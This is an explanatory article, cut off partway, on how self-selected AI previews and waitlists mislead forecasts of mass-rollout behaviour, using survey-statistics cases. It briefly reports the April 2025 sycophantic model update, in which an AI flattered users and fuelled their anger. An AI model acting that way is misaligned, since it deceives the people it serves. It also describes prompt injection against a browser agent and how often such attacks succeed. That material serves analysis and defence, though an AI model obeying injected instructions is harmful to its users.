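# Why opt-in AI previews and waitlists mispredict behavior at mass rollout

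## What previews, waitlists and staged rollouts are meant to predict

A preview is a release of a product to a limited group of people before the mass rollout, when the company releases it to all its intended users. Software firms have long run previews, called beta tests, and AI developers run them for chatbots, search features and agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). People get access by signing up, waiting in a queue, paying for a higher subscription or receiving an invitation. The mass rollout follows weeks or months later. When the company decides whether to go ahead with it, part of what it knows about how ordinary people use the product comes from the preview.

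That decision rests on a prediction about the target population, the people the mass rollout will reach. Many of them would never have signed up for a preview or waitlist. Some will not choose the product at all, because a default-on feature appears for everyone unless they turn it off, which is sometimes impossible. Selection bias is the error that arises when the people observed differ systematically from the people of interest. An opt-in preview is prone to this error by design because it admits only people who ask, though other things can also make the forecast wrong.

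### The kinds of gate

Companies control early access in several ways:

- Opt-in lab: anyone eligible can ask for access to an experimental feature. Google added AI Mode, a version of its search engine that replies with long AI-written answers, to its Search Labs program on March 5, 2025, as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils Expanded AI Overviews and Experimental AI Mode* reported.
- Waitlist: people apply and then queue. Microsoft kept one for the chatbot in its Bing search engine for three months, until May 2023.
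- Invitation: the company picks the testers. Before the Labs launch of March 2025, Google had already collected feedback on AI Mode from its own staff and from "trusted testers", according to Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode*.
- Paid tier: access comes with an expensive subscription. Axios' *Google is putting more AI in more places* (2025) described Google AI Ultra, a $250-a-month plan of May 2025 that included several of the company's most powerful agents and models.
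- Partner access: the developer releases the product to firms or testers it has chosen. By March 2022 OpenAI had tried out the writing of long texts with a small number of customers, as it recounted in OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). Restricted releases of 2026 took this form as well.
- Percentage rollout: a randomly chosen share of users or traffic gets the new version, and the company raises the share in steps. On May 1, 2025, Google announced that a "small percentage" of people in the US would soon see AI Mode without signing up.
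- Regional rollout: one country or group of countries goes first. Later that month, Google released AI Mode across the US with no Labs sign-up, as it announced in Google's *AI in Search*.

One product can pass through most of these, as AI Mode did in about eleven weeks. A product can also combine several gates. 9to5Google noted that anyone could join the AI Mode waitlist but that paying subscribers got in first. In August 2025, Anthropic sought 1,000 testers for Claude for Chrome, an agent that clicks buttons and fills in forms in the user's web browser. Testers needed Anthropic's Max subscription, which BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* priced at $100 or $200 a month, and then had to join a waitlist.

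### What a release decision needs to know

Before releasing a product to everyone, a company wants to predict what people will use it for, how satisfied they will be, how often it will fail them, and how they will abuse it.

The other three depend heavily on how people use the product. Satisfaction scores and failure rates are averages over whatever tasks people bring to it, so both can change when the tasks change, even if the software stays the same. For example, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier.

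User satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a model is failing. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. Before launch, OpenAI had run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the new or old version and compares the results. The small number of people who tried the new model liked it, so the company launched the update. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The test had measured satisfaction, but nobody had set up a measure of sycophancy.

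Abuse is the hardest of the four to foresee through planning alone. OpenAI's early safeguards for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, focused on political disinformation. The company later stopped hundreds of actors who wanted to use the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of the model's output because it thought long articles were the danger, but a trial with a few customers showed that the cap had little effect on policy violations. The trial did not need to resemble the eventual user base to correct this wrong guess.

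### How a preview filters people

People in the target population must pass through four filters before a product manager sees their feedback. They have to hear about the preview, apply, be admitted, and then keep using the product and report back.

Suppose that an email service with ten million users adds an AI assistant and opens a waitlist. Two million of the users are enthusiasts who follow technology news, and the other eight million just want to read their mail. Enthusiasts are more likely to hear of the preview (30% against 5%) and to apply if they do (40% against 10%). The company admits paying subscribers first, so half of the enthusiasts who apply get in, but only a quarter of the other applicants do. Half of the admitted enthusiasts stay and send feedback, against a fifth of the others admitted. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to previews generally.

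| Step | Enthusiasts | Everyone else | Enthusiasts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the email service | 2,000,000 | 8,000,000 | 20% |
| Hear of the preview | 600,000 | 400,000 | 60% |
| Apply | 240,000 | 40,000 | 86% |
| Gain admission | 120,000 | 10,000 | 92% |
| Keep using it and report back | 60,000 | 2,000 | 97% |

No single step is implausible, but the ratios multiply. Enthusiasts are 6 times as likely as other users to pass the first filter, then 4, 2 and 2.5 times as likely to pass the next three, so they are 120 times as likely to end up in the feedback. If 80% of enthusiasts like the assistant and 40% of everyone else do, the feedback will show about 79% approval, compared with 48% among all ten million users. A preview ten times the size, filtered in the same way, would give the same 79%.

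The company directly controls only the admission step. If it drew names from the waitlist at random, the people it admitted would resemble the applicants, 86% of whom are enthusiasts, and 94% of the feedback would still come from enthusiasts. Some exclusions at this step are unrelated to enthusiasm. In 2024 Google kept Workspace accounts, which employers and schools manage, out of Search Labs, so it could not use Search Labs to learn how people search from work or school accounts.

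In 2010, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, sent a short survey to everyone using the Firefox 4 beta. Over 30,000 people answered, roughly 7% of beta users. *Who Are Our Firefox 4 Beta users?* (2010) reports that 96% of respondents were male, over three quarters were younger than 35, and 71% rated themselves technically advanced. Mozilla called the sample "far from representative" of Firefox users in general. The survey can't show how much of this skew came from who installed the beta and how much from who chose to answer, but a company that relies on voluntary feedback faces both filters. Another Mozilla study suggests that such a sample would overstate satisfaction, since expert users were significantly more satisfied with Firefox than intermediate users, who were much more satisfied than beginners. That study's sample wasn't representative either.

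Self-selection does not distort everything, though. When Mozilla asked users of its pre-release versions to share performance data, fewer than 3% agreed. Mozilla's *Comparing the Bias in Telemetry Data vs The Typical Firefox User* (2011) compared opt-in users' browser start-up times for November 2011 with those from nearly all Firefox installations. The estimated difference was about 2%, well within the margin of error, plausibly because start-up time depends mostly on the computer and the program, and much less on why someone opened the browser. A preview of an AI product may likewise accurately show how fast answers arrive while badly misleading the company about what people will ask.

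### Three reasons a mass rollout can differ

A launch can go differently from its preview because the testers were unrepresentative of later users, the product changed, or the circumstances around it changed. A company that confuses these causes will choose the wrong remedy.

In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic asked for trusted testers who were comfortable with an AI system acting in their browser and had no safety-critical or otherwise sensitive setups. This was a sensible choice for a safety pilot, but people careful enough to fit that description and willing to pay at least $100 a month probably browse differently from the average person.

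The product usually changes during a preview. Microsoft said it changed Bing's chatbot weekly while the preview ran. In the same March 2025 announcement that opened AI Mode to testers, Google moved AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, to a newer model in the US. It also began to show them more often for some kinds of question and opened them to teenagers and to people who had not signed in. A comparison of AI Overviews before and after that date would therefore reflect changes in both the product and its users. Restrictions also limit what a preview can reveal. Anthropic blocked Claude for Chrome from financial, adult and piracy sites, so the pilot could not show how the agent behaves there, and quotas or rate limits can hide what heavy use would look like.

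Circumstances are everything else that changes at rollout, such as publicity, the number of users, the arrival of attackers and the absence of a warning label. People in Search Labs have agreed to try features that Google describes as "in development" and of varying quality, and they can switch those features off. Someone who sees the same answer at the top of an ordinary results page hasn't agreed to a trial, and may well trust the answer more or be less forgiving of its mistakes.

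Scale alone can create a gap between preview and launch, even if the people and the product stay the same. If each request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, a preview with 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. With a million requests after launch, at least one such answer is almost certain. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast such failures. They sampled a model's answers to the same request many times to estimate the probability of a bad answer, even when no single test had produced one. The highest of these probabilities grew in a regular way with the number of requests, so they extrapolated to larger numbers. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

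The method assumes that the small and large samples come from the same distribution of requests. The researchers generated their requests with a language model. They suggested that data from a beta test could partly correct for a mismatch between test and deployment, but not for changes over time. An opt-in beta test corrects less of the mismatch, since its requests come from the people who passed the filters.

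Attackers make prediction harder because they respond to the launch. Anthropic's main worry about its browser agent was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to trick the AI system into harmful actions. In 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Those figures cover attacks that Anthropic's testers thought of, and criminals have more reason to invent new ones when millions of people have the agent than when a thousand do.

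### Finding faults and forecasting

Companies mostly describe previews as a way to find faults and prevent harm, and previews are well suited to that. Anthropic argued that internal testing "can't replicate the full complexity of how people browse in the real world", and wanted its pilot to reveal unsafe behavior and new attack patterns so that it could train its safeguards to catch them. Microsoft credited its Bing preview with lessons from "real-world testing and feedback". OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks exposed failures that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations and added monitoring before it let people back in. Employees of an AI company are very unrepresentative of the public, but the failures they found were still real.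 Small releases also limit the damage in the meantime, and OpenAI has given a further reason that requires no prediction, which is to "give society time to adapt".

Software engineers distinguished between finding defects and measuring reliability long before chatbots. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls the first "debug testing" and the second "operational testing". Testers looking for defects can use any inputs that seem likely to break the program. To estimate how often it will fail in service, they need inputs drawn from the same statistical distribution as real use. Otherwise, the number of failures they count has no technically defensible connection to the failure rate customers will experience.

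Their analysis also shows that representativeness can matter even when the goal is to find bugs. Debug testing may uncover many failures that would almost never occur in operation, in which case repairing them barely improves the software. Testing on realistic inputs tends to find the most common failures first. So a preview full of enthusiasts can produce a long and accurate list of bugs in the wrong order of importance. Mozilla's *Pocket Guide* still describes the Firefox beta as a version for developers and early adopters, who are well suited to finding bugs.

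Problems start when a company forecasts demand from feedback it gathered to improve a product. Google introduced AI Mode as an experiment that it would improve with feedback from the people "most eager to try it out". Eight weeks later, in *New ways to interact with information in AI Mode*, it dropped the waitlist because of "incredibly positive feedback" and announced a small test outside Labs because "our power users are finding it so helpful". Power users' enthusiasm is weak evidence of how everyone else will respond. The test was better suited to predicting demand because it showed the feature to people who had not asked for it, but Google began releasing AI Mode to the whole US on May 20, less than three weeks after announcing the test on May 1.

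## Survey statistics: how far a self-selected sample can be off

In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* received over two million replies to a mail-in poll and predicted that Alf Landon would beat President Franklin Roosevelt in a landslide. Roosevelt won every state except Maine and Vermont. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, by Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, explains that the magazine had polled mostly its own subscribers and people who owned cars or telephones, groups that included too few Roosevelt supporters. George Gallup and other pollsters came reasonably close to the result with much smaller samples that resembled the electorate.

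The *Digest* poll was wrong despite its two million replies. Likewise, a preview ten times the size would not have changed the 79% approval for the invented email assistant. Survey statisticians can now say exactly how sample size and self-selection combine to produce an error, and when a correction works.

### Meng's identity

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), published a formula for the error of any sample average. The error is the average among the people observed minus the average in the whole target population:

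error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample. The standard deviation σ measures how much the outcome varies from person to person, where the outcome could be anything from minutes of use to whether someone cancels a subscription. The correlation between the outcome and being in the sample is ρ. It is zero if people with high and low values of the outcome are equally likely to be in the sample, and negative if people with high values tend to stay out.

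The derivation starts by giving each person in the population a 1 if they are in the sample and a 0 if not, then multiplying each person's outcome by that number. The sample average equals the population average of these products, divided by f. Subtracting the true average leaves the covariance between the outcome and the 1s and 0s, again divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the 1s and 0s is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives √((1 − f)/f), the middle term of the formula.

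This is algebra, so it holds for every sample, however people got into it, as long as their recorded answers are true. It also explains why random sampling works so well. In a random sample, chance alone produces a tiny correlation, typically around 1/√N in a population of N people. As the population grows, this correlation shrinks by just enough to cancel the effect of sampling a smaller share, so a pollster can learn about 200 million people from a thousand of them.

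When people choose for themselves whether to take part, the correlation need not be close to zero. If it stays at a fixed value other than zero, the error, relative to that of a random sample of the same size, grows with the square root of the population. Meng calls this the Law of Large Populations. Collecting more data helps much less than one might expect, because √((1 − f)/f) is still 1 when the sample includes half the population and approaches zero only when it includes nearly everyone. By Meng's calculation, with a correlation of 0.05, a survey of half of all eligible US voters, about 115 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

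Real correlations can be smaller and still make a very large sample no more accurate than a small random one. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large online survey of the 2016 election. He applied that figure to a hypothetical pool of 2.3 million respondents, or 1% of eligible voters, his rough guess at how many people all the polls had reached together. The pool's effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be as accurate, was again about 400.

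The usual margin of error doesn't account for self-selection bias, because it depends on the number of respondents and assumes that they are a random sample. As a biased sample grows, the margin shrinks around the wrong number, which makes people more confident in it. Meng named this the Big Data Paradox.

### A preview with a million users

Suppose a company with 200 million users wants to forecast how many will act on a wrong answer from its new AI assistant in a given month. About 10% of users are experienced with such assistants, and 2% of that group make this mistake. Among the other 90%, the rate is 5%. The company runs an opt-in preview with a million people, 80% of whom are experienced. These numbers are invented, but early chatbot users do differ measurably from later ones.

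| | Practised users | Other users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 20,000,000 | 180,000,000 | 200,000,000 |
| Act on a wrong answer | 400,000 (2%) | 9,000,000 (5%) | 9,400,000 (4.7%) |
| In the preview | 800,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Act on a wrong answer in the preview | 16,000 (2%) | 10,000 (5%) | 26,000 (2.6%) |

The rate is 2.6% in the preview and will be 4.7% at mass rollout, so a forecast based on the preview is 2.1 percentage points too low. The assistant is the same in both cases, and each group behaves the same way before and after launch, so the error comes entirely from the different mix of people.

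Meng's identity gives the same error. The preview covers 0.5% of the population, so √((1 − f)/f) is √(0.995/0.005), or about 14.1. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 4.7% is √(0.047 × 0.953), or about 0.212. Of 200 million users, 26,000 are in the preview and act on a wrong answer, a share of 0.00013. If joining the preview and acting on a wrong answer were unrelated, that share would be 0.005 × 0.047, or 0.000235. The difference, −0.000105, is the covariance. Dividing it by the standard deviations of joining (0.0705) and of acting on a wrong answer (0.212) gives a correlation of about −0.007. Multiplying −0.007 by 14.1 and by 0.212 gives −0.021, the 2.1-point error.

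A correlation of −0.007 is larger than it looks, because a negative correlation cannot be large when the sample covers a small part of the population and the outcome is rare. Even if nobody in the preview ever acted on a wrong answer, the correlation would only reach about −0.016.

The effective sample size is the number of randomly chosen users that would give an equally bad estimate. A random sample of m people has a typical error of σ/√m. Setting this equal to 0.021 gives m = σ²/0.021² = 0.0448/0.000441, or about 102, so a million volunteers give an estimate about as accurate as one from 100 users chosen at random. A random sample of 1,000 would typically miss by about 0.7 points, a third of the preview's error. The conventional margin of error for the preview would be only about 0.03 points, so a company that trusted it would be very confident in a figure that was off by nearly seventy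 times that margin.

Admitting ten million people in the same way would not help. Practised users would still be 36 times as likely as others to get in, so they would still make up 80% of the preview, which would still show 2.6%. In the identity, the quantity term would fall from 14.1 to about 4.4, but the correlation would strengthen from −0.007 to about −0.023 and cancel the gain. The company would do far better to change who gets in. If it kept the preview at a million people but cut the practised share to 40%, the preview would show 3.8%, and the effective sample size would rise from about 100 to about 550.

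### Reweighting and its assumption

If the company knows which users are practised, it can correct the forecast without recruiting more testers. It gives practised testers less weight and other testers more, so that each group's share matches its share of the target population. Practised users make up 80% of the preview but 10% of the population, so each gets a weight of 10/80, or 0.125. The rest make up 20% of the preview and 90% of the population, so each gets a weight of 90/20, or 4.5. With a rate of 2% among practised users and 5% among the rest, the reweighted estimate is 10% of 2% plus 90% of 5%, or 4.7%, which matches the true rate in the population.

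Now suppose that the unpractised people who volunteer are more careful than those who don't, so they act on a wrong answer 3% of the time, while unpractised users as a whole still do so 5% of the time. The preview rate is then 2.2% (80% of 2% plus 20% of 3%), and reweighting raises it to 2.9% (10% of 2% plus 90% of 3%). The rate at mass rollout is still 4.7%, so even exactly the right weights remove only 0.7 of the 2.5 percentage points of error. Reweighting increases the effective sample size from about 72 to about 138.

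Reweighting by practice works only if, within each group, people who join behave like people who don't, and here they didn't. It corrects the proportions of practised and unpractised people, but it can't correct for unpractised volunteers being more careful than ordinary unpractised users, because everyone the company could give more weight to is also a volunteer.

The company could not detect the error from the preview data. Rates of 3% and 5% among the unpractised testers are equally plausible, and the company has no unpractised users outside the preview to compare them with. Meng points out that, in general, researchers cannot estimate the correlation between joining a sample and the outcome from the sample alone, since everybody in it has joined. If they could, the identity would let them calculate the exact error of any survey without any information about the people missing from it.

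Uneven weights also make the quantity term larger, as Meng showed in a version of his identity for weighted averages. The weights of 0.125 and 4.5 roughly double it, so weighting reduces the error only if it cuts the correlation by more than about half. When the unpractised volunteers behave like other unpractised users, the correlation drops to about zero, and the larger quantity term adds almost no error. When those volunteers are unusually careful, the correlation falls by about 64%, but the larger quantity term offsets much of that gain.

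### The Xbox election poll

One of the best-known successful corrections of a self-selected sample used an opt-in poll that Wang and colleagues ran on Microsoft's Xbox game console during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Respondents could say once a day whom they would vote for if the election were held that day, and 345,858 people gave 750,148 interviews. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with about 52% of the two-party vote.

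Before their first poll, respondents gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and 2008 vote. The researchers divided the electorate into 176,256 cells, one for each possible combination of these traits. Many cells had few respondents or none, so averaging the responses in each cell would not have worked. The researchers fitted a statistical model that estimated support for Obama in each cell, using data from similar cells where a cell had little of its own. They then averaged these estimates, weighting each cell by its share of the electorate in exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008.

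On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate was 0.6 points from the result. The state and demographic estimates were also close, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Across the 50 states and Washington, DC, the average error was 2.5 points. Among women aged 65 and over, who are not typical Xbox users, the estimate of Obama's support was 49.5%, against 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll. The researchers used population shares from 2008 so that the method could in principle have run live, but they wrote it up after the result was known, which is an easier test than publishing a forecast beforehand.

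The political questions mattered as much as the demographic ones. A person's party and last vote strongly predict their next vote, and they also affect whether that person answers a poll. Using the same Xbox panel, Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted first for demographics and then for party affiliation as well. They found that much of the movement in the polls came from Democrats and Republicans responding at different rates, and little from people changing their minds. *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, combined conventional polls with two panels that questioned the same people repeatedly. It also found that campaign events changed who was in the daily samples more than how people intended to vote. Gelman explains that supporters of a candidate who is doing well are more likely to answer.

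Companies that collect voluntary feedback could mistake a change in who responds for a change in opinion. If satisfied testers answer more often after a well-received update, the score will rise even if nobody has changed their mind.

### The COVID-19 vaccine surveys

In early 2021, statisticians had a rare chance to check very large surveys against an outside count, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was compiling the number of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared this count with three online surveys.

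The largest of three surveys of US COVID-19 vaccine uptake, run by the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 in each round, and a poll by Axios and Ipsos had about 1,000. In May 2021, the Delphi–Facebook survey overestimated uptake by 17 points and Household Pulse by 14. Axios–Ipsos was off by 4.2 points, and its confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of its 11 rounds.

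Errors in the CDC's records alone can't explain these gaps. If the CDC count were wrong by 5%, the overestimates would still be between 14 and 20 points for Delphi–Facebook and between 11 and 17 for Household Pulse. In April, a week of Delphi–Facebook responses had an effective sample size below 10. The formula from the worked example gives a similar figure of at most about 9 for May, since the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.25, which is then divided by the square of 0.17. In the Harvard Gazette's *2 early vaccination surveys worse than worthless thanks to ‘big data paradox’* (2021), Meng argued that a big but biased survey can be worse than no survey.

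Both large surveys started with random selection. *Leveraging 13 million responses to the U.S. COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey* describes how Facebook showed an advertisement to a new random sample of its active users each day and sent those who clicked on it to the questionnaire. The Census Bureau drew households at random from its address list, but it could contact only the roughly 81% for which it had a mobile number or email address. According to *Reasons for COVID-19 Non-Vaccination from 2021 to 2023*, 6.4% responded in the round of January 2021 and 7.4% in the round that ended on May 10. The people invited were close to a random sample of those each survey could reach, but the people who responded were not. A company that emails a preview invitation to randomly chosen users and studies those who click the link has the same problem.

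Both surveys also weighted their responses. Facebook's weights covered age, gender, state and other attributes it had found to correlate with survey answers, but not education or race. Even after weighting, adults without a college degree made up 57% of the Delphi–Facebook sample, against 69% of the population, and the shortfall was nearly 20 points among those who had not gone beyond high school. These adults were less likely to have had a vaccine, so underrepresenting them raised the estimate. Household Pulse weighted on education and race, and its sample matched the population on both, but it still overestimated uptake by more than ten points in late May.

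Bradley and colleagues tested how much the choice of weights mattered by reweighting one March round of the Axios–Ipsos poll using only age and gender. The error rose by about one point, which left the poll 2 points too high, while Delphi–Facebook was 11 points too high at about the same time. Recruitment probably mattered more. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from a random sample of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home.

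The researchers could not show which missing trait explained the rest of the error. They suspected living in a rural area and political partisanship, which correlates with both getting vaccinated and answering surveys. Neither large survey recorded partisanship. Even if the surveys had, the researchers would have had no firm population shares to weight towards, because US census agencies cannot ask about partisanship and no undisputed figure exists for its distribution among all adults.

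Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped run the Delphi survey, rejected the criticism in *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an earlier draft of Bradley and colleagues' paper. They argued that the survey served its purpose well, that Meng's framework applies only to estimating a population average, and that it does not account for measurement error. They wanted critics to judge a survey by its intended uses and all its sources of error. The Delphi survey's organisers had always described its purpose as comparing places, periods and groups. In the final version of their paper, Bradley and colleagues answered that the Delphi group had also published estimates of total uptake, and that comparisons over time were wrong too, because both large surveys exaggerated how fast uptake was rising.

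The objection is partly valid for surveys, and for previews that a company uses to find faults or compare two versions. But it does not justify using a preview to forecast behavior at mass rollout, because that forecast estimates a population average. The exaggerated trend also matters for companies. The surveys were off by only a few points in January, when few people could get a vaccine, and the error grew as more could. The same kinds of people may have been answering throughout, but the difference between them and everyone else came to matter more. A preview that was accurate in its first month could likewise become inaccurate even if the same kinds of people keep joining.

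### Why one correction worked and the others did not

| Survey | Sample | What the weights covered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox, 2012 | 345,858 people over 45 days | Sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology, 2008 vote | 0.6 points on the eve of the election |
| Delphi–Facebook, 2021 | About 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state, other attributes known to Facebook | 17 points too high in May |
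| Household Pulse, 2021 | About 75,000 a round | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | 14 points too high in May |
| Axios–Ipsos, 2021 | About 1,000 a round | Gender, age, race, education, region, metropolitan status, income, and party in 6 of 11 rounds | 4.2 points in May |

How skewed a sample looks is a poor guide to how wrong its estimates will be. The Xbox sample was 93% male, but the researchers could correct for this because they knew each respondent's sex and the share of women in the electorate. After weighting, the Household Pulse sample looked like a good cross-section of the country, but its estimates were still far off because the people who answered differed from those who did not in some way the weights did not cover.

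The Xbox researchers also recorded an unusually useful set of traits. They asked people how they voted last time, which is nearly the same as asking how they will vote next, and they used exit polls to estimate how many voters of each kind to expect. Once they knew a respondent's party, ideology and past vote, knowing that the person owned an Xbox and liked answering polls probably added little to predicting their choice. This is like recording both practice and carefulness in the worked example.

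Sample size did help at this stage. A poll of 1,000 people that was 93% male would have included about 70 women, far too few to model their votes by age and state, while the Xbox sample included thousands. A large opt-in sample can therefore be valuable if the company has recorded the traits that made people join, because it includes enough people from underrepresented groups to give them more weight. If the company hasn't recorded those traits, a larger sample only makes the results seem more reliable than they are.

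Elections are a favourable case, so one good result in 2012 does not prove that the method would work for AI products. Past votes predict future votes very well, and no known trait predicts with similar accuracy whether somebody will trust a chatbot's advice about a medicine or try to make it produce something harmful. Careful recruitment does not guarantee success either. Bradley and colleagues looked at three more small or medium-sized online surveys, and two also missed the CDC benchmark.

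### When an opt-in sample is harmless

An opt-in preview gives a sound forecast when people's reasons for joining are unrelated to the outcome, which in Meng's terms means ρ is close to zero. The testers can still be atypical in other ways, as Mozilla's comparison of browser start-up times showed. Meng stresses that a dataset has quality only in relation to a particular question.

The forecast is also safe if people barely differ in the outcome, so that σ is close to zero. For example, if a bug locks every account out of a feature, any hundred testers will find it. The forecast is also safe if nearly everyone is in the sample. Meng compared records that cover 80% of US eligible voters with a 1% random survey that 60% of those sampled answer. He judged that the records would probably be more accurate, but he was no longer confident of this at 50% coverage. Few previews cover close to half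 of the target population.

In all other cases the company depends on reweighting. It has to record the traits of each tester that affect both joining and the outcome, and know how common each combination of those traits is in the target population. The preview must also include at least some people of every important kind, or the company needs a model good enough to predict their outcomes. If a preview has no users over 70, there is no one in that group to weight more heavily. Bradley and colleagues argue that anyone who uses an unrepresentative sample has the burden of explaining why the outcome is independent of whatever made the sample unrepresentative.

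An outside benchmark can sometimes replace that argument. From June 2021, another survey programme, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, weighted its COVID-19 surveys to match the CDC's vaccination count, so its error on that question was zero by design. A company has no such count before launch, because that is what it wants to forecast. After several launches, it could compare each preview with what followed and correct the next one by the typical error. Meng suggests something similar for elections. The correction would work only if the next preview attracted the same kind of people for the same reasons.

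Companies usually know traits such as a user's country, language, subscription and sometimes age. They rarely know how curious, cautious or tolerant of errors a user is, though these traits are more plausible reasons for joining a preview of unfinished software. A company could ask testers to rate their own curiosity, but to weight the sample by their answers, it would also need to know how curious its other users are. Surveying those users would introduce the same bias, since curious people are more likely to respond. The vaccine surveys had this problem with partisanship, which they did not record for respondents and had no reliable figure for in the population.

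Some of these traits also change during the preview. A tester who has noticed several mistakes by the assistant may start checking its answers, so tolerance for mistakes measured at the end is partly a result of the preview. The Xbox researchers avoided a similar problem by asking respondents for their party and past vote before their first poll.

A company's closest equivalent to past vote may be its own usage history. An email provider knows which of its users, including those who ignored the waitlist, turned on earlier optional features in the first week, months later or never. Weighting testers by that record would account for curiosity better than weighting them by age or country. It would still miss differences between people with the same history, such as how carefully they check an answer, and it wouldn't help with users who first join at launch.

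## Field experiments: volunteers, lottery winners and first partner sites

Unlike reweighting, an experiment can show what people who never volunteered would have done with a product, if it gives the product to some of them anyway. Researchers outside AI have come close to doing this with an electricity tariff, public health insurance and a letter about energy use.

### Electricity prices in Sacramento

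In 2011 the Sacramento Municipal Utility District, a publicly owned electricity company in California, began recruiting randomly chosen households for new tariffs starting the next summer. One, critical peak pricing, charged 75 cents per kilowatt-hour from 4 to 7 p.m. on twelve days each summer, which the utility announced at least a day ahead. The standard price was 9 to 18 cents, and households on the new tariff paid slightly less than the standard price at all other times. The utility hoped they would use less power when it was most expensive to supply.

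Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues analyzed the results in *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (2020). The utility invited 9,190 households to sign up for the tariff and told another 846 they would be enrolled unless they declined. A control group of 45,839 households heard nothing about the tariff. The two offers used almost the same materials, so the main difference was whether a household that did nothing was enrolled.

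| Critical peak pricing | Opt-in | Default-on |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled at the start | 20.1% | 96.0% |
| Enrolled after the second summer | 18.9% | 89.4% |
| Cut in use per enrolled household | 0.658 kW | 0.330 kW |
| Cut in use averaged over the whole group | 0.129 kW | 0.305 kW |

Households typically used about 2.5 kilowatts during the expensive hours. Volunteers cut that by about 26%, and households in the default-on group that stayed enrolled cut it by about 13%.

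If the utility had run only the opt-in trial and assumed that everyone would respond like the volunteers, it would have forecast an average cut of 0.63 kilowatts per household at 96% enrollment, about twice the 0.305 that the default-on group achieved. If it had used the average for everyone it invited, 0.129, it would have forecast less than half the actual cut. An opt-in trial can therefore overstate how strongly each user will respond while understating the total effect.

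To recruit volunteers, the utility mailed two packets, hung notices on doors and telephoned households almost daily for two months. About half of those who joined did so during the phone campaign. The utility had expected 10% to 15% to opt in, and about half of the default-on group to stay. Enrollment also depends on who is invited. Fowlie and colleagues mention a smaller trial in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where 64% opted in to a similar tariff, compared with a typical 2% to 10%. The people invited there had already agreed to take part in an experiment.

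### People who merely stayed enrolled

Most households in Sacramento would neither have signed up when invited nor left when enrolled automatically, so their enrollment depended on the default. Fowlie and colleagues call these households passive consumers. Their share is 75.9%, the difference between the 96.0% who stay when enrolled automatically and the 20.1% who join when invited. Nobody can identify them individually, because a household that stays after automatic enrollment might also have volunteered if asked.

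Averaged over all households, the default-on group cut its use by 0.176 kilowatts more than the opt-in group did. Passive consumers, who make up 75.9% of households, must account for this difference, so they cut their use by about 0.23 kilowatts each on average. The researchers' full statistical model gives 0.242, a little over a third of the volunteers' cut. The calculation assumes that natural volunteers respond equally strongly whether they sign up or are enrolled by default. If signing up makes people try harder, the volunteers' figure is too high and the passive consumers' figure too low.

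The gap was wider on the utility's other tariff, which charged a moderately higher price between 4 and 7 p.m. every working day. During those hours on the same hot days, volunteers cut their use by 0.480 kilowatts and passive consumers by 0.051, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. This comparison is less reliable because the utility had warned potential volunteers for that tariff that a random draw might delay their start until 2014, which could have discouraged some of them from signing up.

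Under critical peak pricing, the gap also narrowed over time. Volunteers cut their use by 0.71 kilowatts in the first summer and 0.59 in the second, while passive consumers' cuts grew from 0.19 to 0.31. Volunteers' response went from nearly four times as strong as passive consumers' to less than twice as strong. The researchers suggest that passive consumers were getting used to the tariff. On the daily tariff, volunteers' response also weakened, but passive consumers' response did not grow.

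A satisfaction survey alone would not have revealed most of this. After the trial, almost 90% of respondents in both groups were very or somewhat satisfied with their tariff. Only 26% of the default-on participants answered, compared with 36% of the volunteers, so the people who cared least may be underrepresented. The clearest difference in the answers was that more volunteers strongly agreed that they wanted to stay on the tariff, while more of the default-on participants had no opinion.

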